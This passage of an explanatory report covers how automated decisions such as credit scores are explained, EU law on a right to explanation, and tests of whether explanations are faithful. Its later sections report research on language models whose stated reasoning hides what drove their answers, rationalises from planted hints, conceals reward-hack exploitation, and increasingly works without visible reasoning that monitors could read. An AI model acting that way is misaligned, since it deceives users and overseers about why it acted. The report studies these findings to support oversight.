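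The applicant will also want a change she can make. She cannot undo a missed payment, though she can have it removed if her bank recorded it by mistake. She would have to wait four and a half years to reach 6.5 years at her address. An extra 9 thousand is a 28% pay rise, so she may not be able to achieve even the closest counterfactual.

The lender can tell the software which inputs are fixed and which can only go up. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published a method for linear models that takes these limits into account. It can also prove that no change available to a particular person would get her accepted. A lender that finds this should tell her, so that she doesn't waste time trying.

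The lender should not withhold inputs the applicant cannot change just because it leaves them out of its suggestions. If the model used age and she learned that she would have passed had she been 20 years younger, she might have grounds for a discrimination complaint.

### When the advice fails

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of 41 thousand would be enough, and she finds a job in another city that pays that much. She has to move, so her time at her address drops to zero, her score is 40 + 41 − 15 + 0 = 66, and the lender refuses her again. The figure of 41 thousand was correct only if nothing but her income changed, and in practice a change in income often comes with other changes.

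The model may also change before she reapplies. If she gets the same pay rise and doesn't move, she will score 72 a year later, since she will also have spent another year at her address. But by then the lender may have raised its pass mark to 75 because more borrowers are defaulting, and it would refuse her even though she did exactly what it suggested.

The lender could date its advice and warn her that the rules may change. It could also promise to honour the advice for a year, which would help her more but require it to make some loans it now considers too risky.

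Suggesting two or three changes to the person affected by the decision, and explaining how those changes were chosen, would partly answer Pamuk's complaint that people cannot tell why a designer chose one change over another.

### Local surrogate models

If a model is too complicated to read, an analyst can approximate it with a simpler one. The simpler one need only work for people similar to the applicant, which is why it is called a local surrogate. The best-known method is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016:

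1. The software creates thousands of imaginary applicants by varying the real applicant's details.
2. It runs the model on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to those who are most similar to her.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the results.

The weights in this simple formula are the explanation. With the invented scorer, LIME would roughly reproduce the lender's own weights of 1, −15 and 2. It is more useful for images and text, where it hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. In the paper that introduced LIME, it highlighted the snow when applied to the classifier for wolves and huskies.

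Anyone who can run the model can use LIME, even an outsider who can't see inside it. But the surrogate may be wrong about people who differ much from the applicant. Suppose the lender stopped counting income above 40 thousand. If all the imaginary applicants earned between 28 and 36 thousand, the surrogate would not reflect this limit, and an analyst relying on it would conclude that 41 thousand was enough. In fact, the applicant would score 40 + 40 − 15 + 4 = 69 at that income. An analyst should therefore run any suggested change through the real model before sending it to anyone. It takes other tests to establish whether a surrogate or a set of Shapley values correctly describes how the model reached its original output.

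### What the applicant can do with each

| | Reason codes | Contributions | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she reads | "Delinquent obligations; length of residence" | Missed payments −9, address −8, income −6, compared with the average applicant | "With no missed payment, you would have passed" |
| Finding a mistake in her records | Shows her which records to check | Also shows which of them cost her most | Helps only if it mentions the record that is wrong |
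| Getting accepted next time | Suggests what to work on but not how much | Shows where she is furthest behind | Gives her a target |
| Objecting to the rule | Shows only that an input counted against her | Shows how heavily each input counted | Shows only what would have been enough |

People can easily misread contributions as advice. The address lowered the applicant's score by 8 points, nearly as much as the missed payment did, but if she had lived there for the average six years she would have scored 69 and the lender would still have refused her. Reason codes can waste her time in a similar way. Suppose the lender had listed insufficient income as a reason and she really earned 36 thousand, not 32. She might spend weeks getting the figure corrected and still be refused, with a score of 65.

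To help her both contest the decision and plan for the next one, an organisation could combine the methods by giving her the score and the pass mark, the contributions with their baseline, and a couple of changes that would have been enough for her to pass. For a model with hundreds of inputs, it would have to select or group the contributions, and she would have to trust those choices.

### The dispute over the GDPR

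In Europe, scholars argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave people a right to reasons for automated decisions. American credit applicants already had a similar right.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". The following year, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. Article 22, which is binding, lets people demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but does not mention explanations.

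Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and her co-authors took this to mean a general description of the system, which a company could write before deciding any case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

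These rights apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with someone.

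### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute about explanations. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had scored her automatically and rated her credit as too poor.

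CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more.

Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her when calculating it. This information suggested that her credit was very good, even though the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

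The administrative court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what Dun & Bradstreet owed her, and it appointed an expert. He or she concluded that CK should get at least:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert added that the company should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. This would have been closer to releasing the system than to explaining a decision. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

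The Court ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". It started with the word "meaningful", which the GDPR's translations render differently. The word used is closer to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right and concluded, much as Selbst and Powles did, that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

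The explanation has to cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain this concisely and in plain language, however complex its system is. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the result it had sent her.

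A company cannot meet these requirements just by sending a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term or require any particular method.

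Under this ruling, the invented lender could probably write something like this:

> We used three facts about you: your income (32 thousand), your payment record (one missed payment) and your time at your address (two years). A higher income and a longer time at your address raise your score, and missed payments lower it. Your score was 61, and we lend to people who score at least 70. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 76.

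The letter leaves out most of the formula. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it cited official guidelines under which companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. CK can separately ask for a copy of her own data and check it for errors, but she has no automatic right to everything she would need to test whether the company's explanation is true.

### When the company claims a trade secret

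EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula could easily qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a company's trade secrets.

The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. Privacy rights are not absolute, and a person's access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets and copyright in software. But someone has to weigh the competing interests in each case, and the outcome should not leave the person with no information.

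A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must therefore give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person should see. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores probably would have.

If the invented lender objected to revealing its weights, for instance, a regulator could inspect them in private and confirm that the missed payment changed the decision. The regulator could then order the lender to tell the applicant so, while letting it keep the rest of the formula secret. This is a sensible compromise, because an applicant rarely needs the part that a competitor would find most valuable, and someone independent still sees the evidence.

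The drawback is that it depends on authorities having enough time and technical skill, and on applicants being willing to wait. CK's case had already produced one final ruling in 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice interpreted the law for her, but the court in Vienna still had to decide the dispute, which the Court of Justice does not do itself, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

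### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only "solely" automated decisions. It does not apply if an official or a loan officer makes the final decision without relying too heavily on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

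The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems for employment, education and access to essential services. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk, as the leasing industry group Leaseurope notes.

The person affected has to ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision. For CK, this would be the phone operator, which might know little about how Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score. A company that buys scores should therefore make sure its contract also entitles it to the reasons for them.

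Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of consumer groups, takes this to mean Article 86 will not apply if someone can get an explanation under the GDPR. It also argues that the Court's account of a meaningful explanation should guide how companies apply Article 86, which seems reasonable because the wording is very similar.

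The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs points out in a company manual (2025) that the article contains no detailed instructions on how to comply. BEUC wants official guidelines to fill this gap. It thinks companies should explain decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they believe they do not have to explain one. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise breaches of the AI Act and complain to a regulator.

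Going by the text of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions it did not postpone took effect on the original date. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

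The postponement may still weaken Article 86 for now. One of the delayed sections contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. The amending law does not settle the point.

Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the Chapter III start date, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

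## Checking whether an explanation is true

European and American law entitle many refused applicants to reasons, but they usually can't tell whether the reasons they get are true. Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a complicated learned model that relies heavily on which web browser people use, but its refusal letters still give a short time at the current address as the main reason. An applicant who moved two years ago would easily believe that, while a letter about her browser would have puzzled her. The explanation is not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision, but someone would have to compare it with the model's behavior to find that out.

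### Changing the inputs

The most direct test is to change the input named in the explanation and see whether the output changes. An auditor could enter the application again with six years at the address instead of two. If the applicant's score stays the same, any statement in the letter that the address lowered it by 8 points is false. The auditor should also change inputs that aren't mentioned in the letter. If switching the browser adds 12 points, the letter is missing something important, even if everything in it is correct.

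The auditor needs to see scores as well as decisions for this. Under the original formula, raising the applicant's income from 32 to 38 thousand lifts her score from 61 to 67. The lender would still refuse her, so an auditor who saw only the refusal might conclude that income didn't count. The auditor could avoid this mistake by raising the income in small steps until the decision changed, at 41 thousand.

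Changing one input at a time can mislead if either of two inputs is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose the lender deducts 15 points once from anyone who has missed a payment, gone overdrawn or both. An applicant who has done both scores 61. If the auditor removes either fact alone, the score stays at 61 and neither seems to matter, but if she removes both, it rises to 76. She therefore has to change related inputs together as well as separately.

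A single letter could be right by luck. To judge the lender's explanations in general, the auditor should choose letters at random and test the claim in each. If she tests 300 and none fails, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the letters would fail.

Explanations of image classifications are harder to test this way. A classifier might fail on a photo with a grey patch because it never saw grey patches in training, even if the patch covers nothing important. To address this, Sara Hooker and her co-authors proposed Remove and Retrain. They delete the parts that an explanation method ranks highest in every picture, train a new model on what remains, and measure how far its accuracy falls. In their tests, several popular methods did no better than picking parts at random. An outsider can run this test only if the developer has released the training data and code.

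### Repeating the explanation

SHAP and LIME usually estimate the effect of each input from a random sample of cases, so they can give different answers on different runs. The refused applicant lost 9 points for the missed payment and 8 for her address. If each estimate can be off by a point, one run might rank the missed payment first and the next might rank the address first, so the main reason given for her refusal would depend on the random sample. The lender should run the method several times. If the order keeps changing, it can take a larger sample or tell her that the two reasons counted about equally.

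A tester can also alter the application slightly. Changing an income from 32,000 to 32,100 should not change the reasons given, unless the model treats the two incomes differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that found explanations from LIME and SHAP inconsistent and unstable.

An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. For example, a lender that printed "length of residence" on every letter would pass. An organisation can also design explanations to hide what its model relies on, so others should test them too.

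### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same output to see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

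To find out how common this is, the researchers applied six methods to several models and compared the explanations in pairs. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only shared inputs that have the same position in both explanations. If one method ranks missed payments first and the address second, while another ranks the address first and income second, their feature agreement on the top two is 1/2 and their rank agreement is 0.

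Some methods agreed poorly even on small models. On records of 4,937 American defendants, with seven inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for a number of defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally worse on a German loan dataset with 20 inputs. For a model that sorted news by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Results on images were mixed. LIME and SHAP, which ranked regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

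Some of this disagreement is harmless, because both methods can be right even when their signs are opposite. For the invented scorer, LIME would give income a weight of about +1 because earning more raises the score, while SHAP would give the applicant's income a contribution of −6 because she earns less than average. The choice of baseline matters too, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that an input can look relevant with one baseline and irrelevant with another.

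*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between explanation methods is informative only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. Before blaming either method, an analyst should check that both explain the same number (for example, the score rather than the probability of default), group the inputs the same way, use the same baseline, and fill in unknown inputs the same way. If one method gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, that method is unstable.

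Few practitioners seem to check whether an explanation is true. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. A better approach is to test the explanations on the model. If one attributes a decision to the address and another to income, the analyst can change each and see how the score changes.

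Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because the methods can share a weakness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them. This may spare users some confusion, but an auditor then can't treat agreement as independent confirmation.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

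An organisation may hope that its staff will use explanations to notice when a system is wrong. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, tested something close to this. They asked participants, mostly master's students preparing for government work, to decide Dutch asylum and residence-permit applications. For some decisions the participants had no help. For others they got a recommendation from a set of written rules, which they could read, or from a machine-learning model, which gave only its estimated certainty. The researchers arranged for half of the recommendations to be wrong. The average numbers of correct decisions out of 30 were:

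| | No help | Machine learning | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Everyone | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 15 of the 30 decisions right. With the written rules, participants must have rejected at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong recommendations on average, but still made about four mistakes in 30. They made about one more correct decision with the rules than with the certainty estimate. Experienced participants made about three more correct decisions than inexperienced ones, although the "experienced" group included foreign students whose experience was applying for a Dutch visa themselves.

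The experiment is weaker evidence for explanations than it first appears. Participants saw either readable rules or an opaque recommendation, never an explanation of the machine-learning model, so the result supports using readable systems rather than explanation methods such as SHAP or LIME. The statistical test compared all three conditions at once, so it does not establish that the gap between rules and machine learning is real. People may also check less carefully when a system is wrong one time in 50 than when it is wrong half the time.

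Explanations of a model's output do not always help people notice when it is wrong. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze.

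An explanation is easier to check if it points to a fact someone can look up. A loan officer who reads "one missed payment, in March" can check this against the bank's record, but if she reads only that payment history contributed −9, she has nothing to check that figure against.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that organisations should avoid most of these problems by basing high-stakes decisions on models simple enough for people to read, instead of opaque ones. Publishing such a model also explains each decision, as it does with the invented scorer.

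She argues that if a simple explanation matched an opaque model in every case, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong. An explanation that is right for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for many problems where the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or number of convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. She and her colleagues had developed a method that searches for the best short list of rules. On data from Florida, it predicted that someone would be arrested again within two years if any of these was true:

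- The person was male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person was aged 21 to 23 and had two or three previous offences.
- The person had more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin's explanation is that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. A milder rule could require organisations to report how accurate the best readable model was.

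*The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) also distinguishes between checking a model and explaining it afterwards. Experts can verify the logic of a rule-based system, but they can only analyse a neural network's results after the fact, using translations that need interpretation themselves.

### Objections to Rudin

Readable models are worse than opaque ones at some tasks. Nobody has written a short formula that identifies tumours in scans or answers questions in English as well as a neural network does, so refusing to use opaque models for these tasks could lead to deaths or make a product useless. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of data, which many decisions about credit, benefits and bail rely on. Even there, somebody has to test it case by case. Suppose an opaque model makes the right decision for 86% of 10,000 applicants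 and the best readable one for 85%. The readable model makes 100 more mistakes, but people can find and appeal them more easily. Reporting both figures, as Rudin suggests, would let a regulator or the public judge that trade-off.

A model made of simple rules can also be hard to follow if it has thousands of them. De Bruijn and colleagues point out that people without training may not understand a system whose logic is clear to experts. A readable model may also depend on inputs that are not readable. If a lender's only rule is to refuse anyone with an outside credit score below 600, the rule is clear, but the applicant still needs to know how the credit agency calculated her score.

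People can also miss errors in a model they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at spotting its large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them. This is a problem if readable models are meant to help staff catch mistakes as they work, but it matters less for auditors, who can take their time.

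Companies have a commercial reason to sell opaque models, as Rudin recognises, because rivals can copy a formula they can read. A government agency choosing a system need not share that preference. If it chose a readable model, it would still have to defend what the formula rewards and penalises, as the web browser example showed. For a decision like the invented lender's, trying a readable model first seems sensible because it makes false explanations much easier to detect.

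### Asking a language model to explain itself

A user can simply ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated roughly how large the answer was, while another determined that it had to end in 5, and together these gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method people learn in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

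Many models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses the text it has already written to produce the rest. But the steps may leave out something that influenced the answer, or the model might have given the same answer without them.

### Planting a hint

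The usual way to test a chain of thought is to plant a known influence and look for it in the reasoning:

1. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that the answer is C. For example, they might add that a professor thinks so.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
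4. They count how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in those cases.

If the model switched to the hinted answer 200 times and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 50 of those cases, its rate would be 25%. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported this rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, using six kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so readers could not spot it by looking for hasty answers.

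Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with open weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers across all models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

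Models acknowledged hints that appealed to a user's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer in only 35.5%. Someone relying on the reasoning would therefore be likely to miss a model's tendency to agree with its user, one of the things she would most want to know about.

These percentages are less exact than they look. In related work, Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a user's opinion, two of the graders agreed barely more often than they would by chance. It is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A model might write that "the professor suggests C" and then give unrelated arguments for C, without saying that the suggestion affected its choice. Some models may also switch answers by chance, leaving no influence to acknowledge. Comparisons between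 models graded in the same way are more reliable than any single figure.

### Other tests of written reasoning

Planted hints test only whether a model's explanation mentions one artificial influence. Other researchers interfere with the reasoning itself. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The results varied considerably between tasks. A newer method makes the model unlearn the content of a particular reasoning step, so that it can't use the same information elsewhere.

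Researchers can also catch unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time, so at least one argument was a rationalisation. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model had done badly on the hint test, which suggests that the two tests measure different failings.

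Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This may reassure someone looking for sabotage, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether the model solved a problem or copied the answer.

Training can make a model's reasoning reflect its decisions less faithfully. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this may happen if developers reward reasoning that looks good. Rewarding only the final answers can have a similar effect, because the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answers. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint earned an undeserved reward. The models learned to exploit the hints, but this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

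Written reasoning can be useful without being fully faithful to how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead measures whether a person can read the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. A teacher could use this kind of reasoning to check a proof, even if the model found the proof another way. But an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her needs the real cause, and a complete, readable argument for rejecting her might not contain it.

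### Solving problems without visible reasoning

Written reasoning on hard problems could once be expected to be at least partly accurate, because if a model could not solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps had to contain much of what it was doing. That reason is getting weaker as models solve harder problems without written working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of this ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had managed only problems worth about 6 minutes.

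In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design also help. Developers pursue better prediction anyway, so this ability is likely to keep growing. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing out its steps can presumably also assess a loan application that way.

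Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its customers summaries instead of the original text, and that several of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A summary is another explanation that someone has to check. The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their answers to the user.

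### Tracing the computation inside a model

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account by examining what happens inside it. This was how the Anthropic team discovered the method behind 36 + 59. Their technique works roughly as follows:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model calculates and passes to the next.
2. They train a second network to translate the activations into patterns that people can recognise, such as one that is active when the text concerns Texas.
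3. They calculate how strongly each pattern raised or lowered the later ones, and draw a diagram of the paths from the prompt to the answer.
4. They switch a pattern off, or replace it with another, and check that the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

When the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is the same kind of test as changing an applicant's address, except that the researchers change a step inside the model rather than an input.

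Tracing can also expose false reasoning. The team gave the model a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that they had got 4. The model's written steps gave a value for the cosine that led to 4. The diagram showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing a value that would produce that answer. When a hint test reveals that a hint changed the answer, tracing can sometimes reveal how.

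The technique currently explains only small pieces of behaviour. The Anthropic team reported in 2025 that it gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. The second network is an approximation too, so its diagrams need the same checks as any other explanation. Developers have begun to use simpler tools called probes in some live products, while the more ambitious methods are still mostly experimental. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect one thing, such as a dangerous request, but it doesn't show why the model responded as it did.

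These checks all require the model's weights. A company that sells access to a model over the internet sends its customers text, but the activations exist only on the computers that run the model, so outsiders without the weights can't record or alter them. Anthropic has published tools for tracing some small open-weight models, which let independent researchers check explanations of those models, but for closed models they depend on the developer. Tracing an answer to matching training documents, as OLMoTrace does, requires the training data instead of the weights and doesn't show the steps inside the model.

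An auditor without access to a language model's weights can still test what it responds to. If a lender used the model to assess applications, the auditor could change an applicant's nationality and nothing else. She would have to run both versions many times, because the model's answers can vary between runs. If it recommended refusal in 30% of runs with one nationality and 45% with the other, she would know that nationality mattered, even if the model's written reasons never mentioned it.

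## How release and explanation each affect trust

Organisations often hope that transparency will make people trust them. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, but the results conflict, partly because researchers use "trust" to mean several different things and partly because many of the experiments do not test release and explanation separately.

### What counts as trust

Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about a system or the people who run it, such as whether they are competent or honest. Stated trust is the attitude people report, for example by agreeing that they would let the system decide their loan application. Reliance is what they do, such as following a recommendation. An applicant may think the invented scorer is accurate and still not want a formula to judge her. Or she may distrust it and apply anyway because every other lender uses something similar.

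Researchers measure perceived trustworthiness and stated trust with questionnaires, often by averaging answers on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure reliance, they can count how often people follow a recommendation. If the recommendation is a number, they can also ask for a guess before and after people see it, and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (recommendation − first guess)

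Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting. She then sees that the model estimates 20%, and revises her estimate to 16%. The weight of advice is (16 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.6, meaning she moved 60% of the way towards the model's estimate.

A person can rely more on a model without making better decisions. Suppose the model gives the officer 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 72 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 right and 12 wrong. Her acceptances rise from 80 to 88, which the lender could report as an increase in trust. But she makes 16 mistakes either way, because she rejects four fewer right recommendations and accepts four more wrong ones. To find out whether her trust is calibrated, a researcher has to know which recommendations were right and count her acceptances of right and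 wrong ones separately.

### Testing access and explanation separately

If a lender published its code and improved its refusal letters in the same month, nobody could tell which of the two had changed applicants' opinions. An experiment can separate them by randomly dividing people into four groups. The results might look like this, with invented averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
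|---|---|---|
| No access | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Access | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Explanation raises trust by 0.8 points when outsiders have no access to the system and by 0.9 when they do, an average of 0.85. Access raises it by 0.2 without an explanation and by 0.3 with one, an average of 0.25. A researcher who compared only the group that had neither with the group that had both would have found a gain of 1.1 points, but couldn't have told how much came from each.

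In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested both parts of his definition of transparency, accessibility and explainability. He expected both to make decisions seem more trustworthy because, according to the theory of procedural fairness, people accept a bad outcome more readily if they think the process was fair.

Grimmelikhuijsen used two scenarios. In one, the government denied someone a visa, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, it suspected someone of welfare fraud, which requires more judgement. Explanation affected trust more than access did. Transparency increased trust in the algorithm and, partly, in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios, so an agency cannot assume that what works for visas will work for fraud investigations. He concluded that access alone is not enough to foster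 citizens' trust.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the study in China. Explanation again increased trust, but this time access had an effect too, and transparency had larger effects when officials had more discretion. A single replication cannot show whether culture or the political system caused the difference, because the two surveys also differed in other ways, such as who answered them and how the translated scenarios sounded.

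Li and Sun (2025), in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, ran two survey experiments that compared access with accountability. Accountability had a stronger influence on trust in both the algorithm and the officials, and its effect on trust in the algorithm depended on how risky the decision was. This fits the earlier point that transparency only supplies information to whoever can demand changes. Li and Sun did not compare accountability with explanation, so their results do not show which of the two an agency should improve first.

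### Why surveys may undervalue access

A survey treats access and explanation unequally. Respondents can read an explanation in full and judge it themselves, but they can hardly inspect code in the few minutes a survey takes. The researcher can only tell them that somebody may inspect it, and has no findings to report because the scenario is invented and nobody has looked at the code.

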